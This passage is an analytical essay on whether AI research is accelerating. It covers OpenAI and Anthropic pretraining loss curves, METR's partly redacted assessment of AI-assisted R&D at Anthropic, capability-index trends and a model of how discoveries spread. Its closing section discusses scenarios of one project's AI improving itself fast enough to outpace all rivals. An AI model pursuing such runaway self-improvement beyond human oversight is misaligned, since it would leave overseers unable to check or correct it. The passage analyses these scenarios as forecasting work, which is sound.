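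More than one of these explanations could be true. The unreleased November model reached 0.732, so the fall had not stopped by then, but one more large run could account for that. If the speed-up came mainly from a backlog, it should fade as OpenAI uses the backlog up, whereas it should last if AI assistance is the main cause.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses partly in return for OpenAI's. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 lists the values and dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced that model in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

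| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
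| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Averaging over characters gives much lower numbers than averaging over tokens, and some text is easier to predict.

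Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November it fell at about 0.022 a year, only 1.3 times as fast. The three unreleased models show a steeper fall, 0.013 in three months, or about 0.05 a year. That is roughly three times the early rate, though over a very short period. 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, which is hard to see in the released models alone. (These rates each use only two points, so a different choice of models would change them.)

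Anthropic's released models don't show a break as large as OpenAI's, which favours a cause specific to OpenAI, such as recovery from two years of trouble. Anthropic's researchers also had strong coding models to help them, so if AI assistance had made pretraining research several times faster everywhere, Anthropic's models should show a similar break. The argument isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could have used its gains to keep training compute low, and it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

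The unreleased models also show how far a company's products can lag behind its internal models. In August, Anthropic already had a model with a loss of 0.238, nearly the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it announced in November. By then, its best internal model had a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's. People outside the company cannot convert that difference into a compute multiplier. With α = 0.15, the multiplier would be 1.4x if the loss floor is zero and 2.7x if the floor is 0.15.

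### Gains that the loss curves miss

Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so a company can make large gains without changing this loss. 机器之心 gives the following figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
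| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored 12 points below o3. OpenAI gained ten points by improving the base model and 22 by training a GPT-4o-level base to reason. The Claude Sonnet models likewise gained 10.5 points from 3.5 to 3.7 with no change in loss. In 2026, Opus 5.5 had a higher AECI score than Anthropic's unreleased August model, 177.4 against 175.8, despite its higher loss.

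These gains matter for the public gap because much of what OpenAI learned between 2023 and 2025 must have concerned training after pretraining. If its base models barely improved, as Mowshowitz concludes, OpenAI stayed close to the frontier through methods whose effects don't appear in its loss curve. An outsider who used only loss would have estimated almost no progress in those years.

The two measures also differ for 2026. According to 机器之心, METR found that the rise in OpenAI's ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in its loss. OpenAI's gains from reinforcement learning may have slowed just as pretraining improved. Benchmarks may also have become less able to separate the best models, or part of the fall in loss may be an artefact.

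Higher scores at a constant loss don't measure efficiency either, because neither company has said how much compute it used for each model's reinforcement learning.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff had access to some of the missing figures. They worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and their effort was equal to that of about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic also gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams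 Building AI*, 2026).

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

The assessment's main public measure is the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how the index works, describes an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few tests link it to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not equivalent. To detect an acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the second slope by the first.

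METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), comparing the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The statistical interval understates the uncertainty, because the ratio depends on the analyst's choices. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower ratio. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that adding the others distorts the comparison. METR also warned that Anthropic's models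 were nearing the top of many of its benchmarks.

### What the unreleased models changed

The evidence for an acceleration is weaker if only released models are counted. An estimate in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put the ratio at about 1.7, and including internal models raised it to about 1.9. The internal models also changed the shape of the trend, which matters more than the higher ratio. According to Mowshowitz, one could still argue from the public data that Anthropic took one large step with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models scored too high for that explanation.

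dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found the choice less clear-cut. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to help researchers, gives 1.69. On either version Anthropic did speed up, but a single step accounts for part of what METR's fit treats as a steady rise.

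Some of the data points for unreleased models may also be less independent than they look. Two of them have the same dates as released models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay takes these to be other versions of the same base models.

Kaplan's December figures, reported by 机器之心, extend the series with AECI scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 for Anthropic's unreleased models of August, September and November. Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model, scored 179.4, which is 6.9 points below the November model, or about three months of progress at the recent trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested it with the settings available to the public and tested its own models with the best internal settings. Anthropic also had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model, so these numbers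 can't establish a lead in capability, let alone in methods.

### How much of the speed-up is algorithmic

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the closest any of the public evidence comes to separating A from C. If a capability score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, then:

yearly rise in score = k × (ln a + ln c)

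Here a is the yearly gain in efficiency, c is the yearly growth in compute, and k is a constant. If c stays the same while the score rises 1.9 times as fast, a has to account for the whole increase. Suppose both factors used to be 4x a year. The new value of a would be:

a = (4 × 4)^1.9 ÷ 4 ≈ 48

The starting values are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the ratio. A ratio of 1.4 would give about 12x a year, and 1.1 would give about 5x. Still, the example shows why a mere doubling of the pace on a capability index could mean an enormous change in methods, if the index keeps its old relation to effective compute. That relation may not hold, because benchmarks can respond strongly to a particular kind of reinforcement learning. "Efficiency" here also includes any gain that doesn't come from training compute, such as better data or better use of time while answering.

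METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. One may be hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report named among the most important factors. Another researcher favoured an explanation that is redacted in the public version and described only as a factor other than AI. nostalgebraist suspects that the break came from large-scale reasoning training, and that the gain reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

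METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The 80% therefore has to come from people working faster with AI, which is harder to measure than a discovery an AI system made by itself.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could say when a removal affected its findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic therefore had at least one estimate of the quantity that outsiders have been trying to infer from benchmarks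 and guesses about compute.

Anthropic said it withheld the material because it was confidential and might help other developers move faster. Taken at face value, this is evidence about Anthropic's lead over its rivals as well as the gap between private and public knowledge. Publishing something that OpenAI and Google already knew would do Anthropic little harm. But Anthropic can't see what its rivals know, so it has reason to withhold anything they might lack. Information other than methods could also help other developers. A competitor could use a forecast or a list of bottlenecks to decide which research to fund, and a smaller company might conclude from a figure for algorithmic progress that a certain result is possible.

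Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to make. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. The public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

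In August, Anthropic said in the public version of an earlier report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but it left out these details, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

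Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when overall progress, for reasons plausibly connected with AI, is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold by the autumn. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

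### What a calculation of the public gap would need

All the figures compare a company with its own past. The public gap compares its methods with the best published ones, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released enough data to measure it. Neither has published the training compute behind each of its losses, a curve showing how loss falls with compute under its current methods, including the floor, or the loss of a model built from a public recipe on the same test.

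OpenAI could supply the last of these fairly easily. Anyone can download an open-weight base model such as DeepSeek's V3, and OpenAI could run it on the code sample used for its own models. To allow for different tokenizers, it would compare the total loss over the whole sample, not the average per token. Suppose V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, turned out to match the loss that OpenAI's current methods reach with 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Then:

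public gap = (3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (6.6 × 10^23) = 5

The figure would apply to pretraining for code at that scale, and someone would have to repeat the exercise with the best public recipe of the day. Reinforcement learning would need a separate comparison that includes its compute.

Calculating one company's lead over the other requires a test that both can use. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. Comparing losses on that dataset would also require compute figures, because a company with a lower loss might simply have used more compute.

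A loss curve also leaves out methods that a company has found but not used. This omission could matter more if developers agree to slow down. Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on pretraining loss would leave companies free to keep improving their algorithms, and that the unused improvements could later leak or allow a sudden catch-up. Anthropic has said that it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. At Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, six weeks of research would yield an improvement of about 1.2x, which would not appear in any model until the run began.

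Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. An evaluator could calculate the public gap and publish only the ratio. The companies might still object, since Pachocki considered even a list of losses helpful to OpenAI's competitors.

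## Whether single developers advance in larger steps than the field

Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, while the decline in Anthropic's loss accelerated much less. One possible reason is that large improvements are rare and reach one company first, so companies speed up at different times. A simple model shows how uneven progress would be if this were true.

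### A model of discovery and diffusion

Suppose that each of five developers finds a method that doubles its efficiency 0.3 times a year on average, at random times. These numbers are invented. Together the five make 1.5 discoveries a year, and if all of them eventually adopt every method, efficiency across the field grows by:

2^1.5 ≈ 2.8x a year

One discovery is therefore worth eight months of average progress. It doubles its finder's efficiency at once, but the geometric mean of the five developers' efficiencies rises by only:

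2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15x

If rivals learn each method L years after its discovery, a developer has an exclusive method whenever it has discovered one in the past L years. The probability of this is 1 − e^(−0.3L).

| Time until rivals learn a method | Chance that a given developer has an exclusive method | Chance that one developer is ahead of all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 40% |
| 1 year | 26% | 50% |
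| 2 years | 45% | 55% |

Any one developer usually has no method that the others lack, but among five developers, at least one often does. If rivals learn methods after six months, the leader is nearly always ahead by a single doubling, and by 4x or more only about 3% of the time. The past cases, in which rivals matched a product within seven months of its disclosure, are closest to the first row.

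The public can learn of methods much later than rivals do. Suppose developers publish each method two years after its discovery, while rivals still learn it after six months. On average, a developer then knows 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 unpublished methods of its own. It also knows the ones that its four rivals found between six months and two years ago, which number 4 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.8. The total is 2.4, so the public gap is:

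2^2.4 ≈ 5x

The public gap is large, although 86% of the time a given developer has no exclusive method.

In the model, four of every five doublings in a developer's efficiency come from its rivals' methods, so a sudden improvement at one company is four times as likely to be late adoption as a discovery of its own. If no method ever spread, each developer would improve by only 2^0.3 ≈ 1.2x a year.

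All five developers are equally good at research in this model, so a regression that assigns each company one fixed efficiency, like the one by Mertens and colleagues, would correctly find no lasting difference between them but miss the temporary leads. The field's progress is also uneven. Together, the five make no discoveries in 22% of years and three or more in 19%.

### Rediscovery, unequal discoveries and scale

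Rivals may find a method themselves before it leaks. Suppose leaks take two years, but each of four rivals would also take two years on average to find the method independently. The first rival would then succeed after about six months, and the chance that a given developer has an exclusive method would drop from 45% to 14%. The other three rivals may still lack the method, so two developers could share a lead over the rest.

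The size of the discoveries matters too. The next table uses the three sizes Amodei mentioned and keeps the field's growth at 2.8x a year and the lag at six months.

| Gain from each discovery | Discoveries a year by all five developers | Chance that a given developer has an exclusive one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 5.7 | 43% |
| 2x | 1.5 | 14% |
| 10x | 0.45 | 4% |

In every row, a developer's exclusive methods are worth about 1.1x on average. With many small discoveries, developers often have a slight lead that hardly matters. With rare tenfold discoveries, one developer has a discovery that no other has about a fifth of the time, and otherwise no developer has a lead. If real discoveries are a mixture of all three sizes, most large leads come from the rare tenfold ones, and a few years of data may contain one or none.

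A company with more compute than its rivals can stay ahead even after everyone knows its methods, if those methods work better at scale. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1x more efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4x more efficient at 10^25. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 3.1x at 10^24. A rival using the same method at 10^24 FLOP would therefore be 1.3x less efficient than a company using it at 10^25. Similarly, a company that increases its largest run from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP gains an extra 1.3x from a method it already had, which outsiders could mistake for a new discovery.

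### Capability trends by developer

Nobody outside the companies can observe these steps in A, but capability scores give a rough test. nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the industry's trend on the ECI hides separate breaks at OpenAI and Anthropic. The highest score among all companies began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist attributes this to OpenAI, which overtook the others and dominated the frontier for a while, so the industry's trend nearly matched its own. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024. Their rate of increase roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

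Many people attribute Anthropic's break to the help its researchers get from AI coding agents. Nobody explained OpenAI's earlier break that way, because agents were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist also points out that each company sped up once, by a similar amount, rather than the frontier speeding up twice and ending up four times as fast. This is what one would expect if both companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and Anthropic did so later.

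Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026 support part of this. The frontier rose by 6 points a year with ordinary models and by 14 points a year with reasoning models. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records in the reasoning period, compared with 4 of the 10 before it. The next table shows how much each company's best public model improved on the same scores from one mid-August to the next.

| Developer | Best score in August 2023 | Gain by August 2024 | Gain by August 2025 | Gain by August 2026 |
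|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 121 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| Google | 115 | 12 | 19 | 11 |
| Best of the three | 126 | 4 | 20 | 12 |

The companies had their fastest years at different times. OpenAI made its biggest gain in the year to August 2025, and Anthropic made its biggest in the following year. But Google also gained 19 points in OpenAI's fastest year, so the 2024 acceleration wasn't limited to OpenAI. And Anthropic's gains grew fairly steadily from year to year.

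Straight lines fitted to each company's record-setting models give similar results. Anthropic's scores rose by about 12.5 points a year up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and by about 19 a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.5 times as fast. Without Fable 5, the ratio is only 1.3. METR's estimate of 1.9 uses Anthropic's internal index and includes unreleased models. OpenAI's scores rose by 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and by 14 a year after the first reasoning model. This sevenfold increase depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain by several points. With the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, the earlier slope is about 6 points a year and the increase is just over twofold.

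Anthropic's first reasoning model counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. The company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and the model scored 7.5 points higher than the best Claude model of four months earlier. Anthropic therefore had the basic method well before its trend steepened. It may not have used reinforcement learning on a large scale until later in the year, in which case the explanation would still hold, but neither company has published the compute figures to check this.

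Yearly gains also give only limited support to the idea that single companies progress less evenly than the field. The three developers gained an average of 8 points in the first year, 18 in the second and 14 in the third. OpenAI's gains varied much more than this average, but Anthropic's and Google's did not. The biggest change, in the year to August 2025, affected all three companies as they adopted reasoning training. But if rivals match most advances within a few months, yearly figures will not show many of the steps that one company takes before the others.

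### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good test because its score jumped clearly. It appeared to make about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic fitted a line that rose 13.6 points a year to the scores of its earlier record-setting models, and found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

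The jump looks much smaller when compared with the whole industry. Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview, but outsiders converted Anthropic's figure into about 161 points on the public scale. Todd had heard that this was probably slightly too high. Even that estimate is only 1.5 points, or about six weeks of progress, above Epoch AI's trend line for early April, and it is well inside the 90% range for the next record.

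| Compared with | Score | Mythos Preview is ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best earlier model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 155.0 | 6.0 |
| Any company's best earlier model (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 158.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry trend in early April 2026 | 159.5 | 1.5 |

Todd at first thought the two indexes might disagree because Anthropic's contained more coding tasks, but a reader pointed out that the converted score came from Anthropic's own data. The difference comes from the baseline used for comparison. Anthropic had been about 3.6 points behind OpenAI, so more than half of its six-point step only closed that gap.

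This fits the model of a large step for one company and a small one for the field, but it doesn't show that a new method caused it. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or catch-up, and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as the earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Todd also considered whether Mythos Preview had learned general skills for long tasks, and whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought AI assistance was still too weak to explain the result, because a 1.6x increase in researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x.

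Anthropic's smaller models also suggest that Mythos Preview's gain came from its size. The company released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it scored only one point above the old trend line. A new method that worked equally well in models of any size should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic had decided how to train it before finding the method. Fable 5, the general-release model of the Mythos class, came out in June, twelve days after Opus 4.8, and scored nearly five points higher, which is too large a difference to attribute to twelve days of research.

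The smaller models soon caught up. Claude Opus 5, released in late July, scored less than a point below Fable 5. dprkay estimated that Anthropic's Opus models were improving by about 35 AECI points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, and noted that the two rates can't both last because the lines would soon cross. One explanation is that Anthropic was distilling the larger models into the smaller ones, but dprkay considered this only partial because the newer Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line.

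However, model size can't explain everything that followed, because the unreleased models that Mowshowitz points to kept improving faster than the old trend. dprkay suggests that when METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, it may have meant the steeper slope rather than the jump. On that reading, Anthropic built a larger model and also began to improve its models faster, but the jump is weak evidence of how good its methods were compared with OpenAI's.

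### Other causes of uneven progress

A company can improve steadily and still appear to advance in steps, because outsiders see only its releases. If its models gain 14 points a year and it releases one every six months, each will be seven points better than the last. Restricted releases can also make a jump appear later than it happened. In Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's jump appears in June, when Fable 5 came out, but selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview since April.

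Companies also choose how much computation a released model may use to answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computation on each answer, on the same day in April 2026. Pro scored three points higher, equal to about eleven weeks of progress at the industry's pace. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* argues that OpenAI's apparent dominance in late 2025 was misleading because Anthropic and Google rarely released models that worked so long on a task.

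Including OpenAI's Pro versions can change whether the company appears to have sped up along with Anthropic in late 2025. With them, OpenAI's best score rose at 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, roughly the same pace as Anthropic's between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. Without them, it rose at only 12 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, about the same pace as in the months before GPT-5.

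New chips arrive in large batches, so compute can grow unevenly too. Suppose a company's compute stays flat for 18 months until a new data centre lets it train with eight times as much. If its methods don't change, its effective compute rises eightfold, as if it had made three discoveries at once that each doubled its algorithmic efficiency.

Failed training runs have a similar effect. If a company's methods improve 3x a year but it can't get a large pretraining run to work for two years, its base models barely improve during that time. The first successful run then shows the whole ninefold gain. gw's account of OpenAI in 2026 fits this pattern. The company really would have advanced in a large step, but the discoveries behind it could have been small and steady.

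The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In its April 2026 tests, Epoch AI found that separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models best described three of its four measures. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. But several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and the three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with few attempts allowed and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

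Even the date of the 2024 break is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April for the ECI, before any company had released a reasoning model, and in October for METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. According to the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, the agreement between the two measures may be misleading. Researchers design benchmarks in response to the models they have, so a flaw common to both measures could make each show an acceleration.

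Scores also change when Epoch AI updates its index. In data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but in the September 2026 version GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. On the older figures, OpenAI had not matched Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2, which it released 23 days later.

With so few models, the estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the break falls. When Anthropic first measured the jump at Mythos Preview, it found that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series.

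A rough calculation shows how large a private discovery would have to be to show up in the index. If methods improve 2.8x a year, as in the model, and compute grows 4x, effective compute doubles 3.5 times a year, and 14 points a year is about four points per doubling. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record extends roughly three to five points either side of its trend, so a 2x private discovery would be hard to distinguish from chance. A tenfold discovery would add about 13 points and should stand out. OpenAI's best score rose by 13.6 points between GPT-4o in August 2024 and o1 in December, the largest rise over so short a time by any of the three companies. Part of that rise came from letting o1 think for longer, so not all of it reflects more efficient training.

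### Catching up and pulling ahead

A steep rise in a developer's scores can mean that it is advancing the frontier or that it is catching up, depending on where it started. Meta's best score in Epoch AI's data rose by nearly 20 points between Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later. That jump was larger than the one at o1, but Muse Spark was still six points behind OpenAI's best model, so Meta had narrowed the gap without advancing the frontier.

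When the full version of OpenAI's o1 came out on 17 December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company, a lead of about six months of progress at the later rate. DeepSeek's R1 cut the gap to three points in January, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to less than one point in February, about a month before Google passed o1.

Anthropic's acceleration in the year to August 2026 was mostly catching up. Its best score rose by 18 points and OpenAI's by 11.7, which took Anthropic from 5.6 points behind to 0.8 ahead. If Anthropic was only adopting what OpenAI already knew, its progress should have slowed to the industry's rate after it drew level. But its unreleased models gained another 10.5 AECI points between August and November, which suggests that catching up was no longer the only cause of its progress.

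Insiders' views on which company was ahead also differed from the ECI ranking. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. In December 2025, however, OpenAI's best model scored five points higher than Anthropic's on the ECI. The insiders cared most about coding agents, and a company can lead in that area while trailing on a broad average.

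A secret method would speed up only the company that had it, whereas better AI assistance should speed up every company with comparable models. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) used this argument to question METR's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI's models were not far behind, so if AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have gained a lot too. According to OpenAI's own figures, its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July. They were also changing far more code, though that doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. AI assistance could still have brought a large benefit, because compute limits the number of experiments and one good experiment may be worth several poor ones.

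### What Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky would expect

Hanson thinks that progress consists of many innovations, most of them small, and that firms constantly copy, buy and borrow from one another. If so, a single developer should stay close to the field, and its lead should depend more on its spending than on any one idea. The scores of the top three companies, which were within about five points of one another in August 2026, fit this view fairly well. Reasoning models fit it less well, because one approach moved OpenAI so far in four months.

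Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, expects faster change than Hanson but thinks competition will keep it fairly smooth. He argues that before anyone builds a system that does something very valuable, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, because large rewards attract many competitors. Big jumps are most likely where few people have been investing. On this view, a developer may take a visible step when it first puts serious money into a neglected method, but well-funded rivals should soon follow, and such steps should become rarer as spending rises. The history of o1 roughly fits this prediction. So does that of Mythos Preview, at least on the converted score, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed after 16 days.

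Yudkowsky expects that one project's AI will become able to greatly improve itself, and that the project will then advance too fast for others to catch up. Until then, its progress could look ordinary, so a record of short leads is only weak evidence against his view. His view depends on assuming that a company makes discoveries faster when its private AI models are better, whereas the model of five developers gives them all the same constant rate of discovery.

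That assumption is easy to change. Cotra estimates that if AI assistance has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, compute multipliers must be arriving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Suppose one of the five developers triples its rate to 0.9 discoveries a year, while the others stay at 0.3. Its average advantage over a rival is then:

2^((0.9 − 0.3) × L)

| Leader's rate of discovery | Average advantage if rivals learn after 6 months | After 2 years |
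|---|---|---|
| 3 times the rivals' | 1.2x | 2.3x |
| 10 times the rivals' | 2.5x | 42x |
| 30 times the rivals' | 20x | about 170,000x |

These figures assume that discoveries never become harder to find, so the largest figures are unrealistic. A threefold advantage in research speed gives a modest lead if rivals learn everything within six months. A much larger advantage would leave rivals far behind even with the same lag, because the leader would make many discoveries before they learned of the first. Christiano's expectation would still hold if rivals had similar AI systems and sped up at nearly the same time. That depends partly on how long a company uses its best models internally before others have access to equally good ones.
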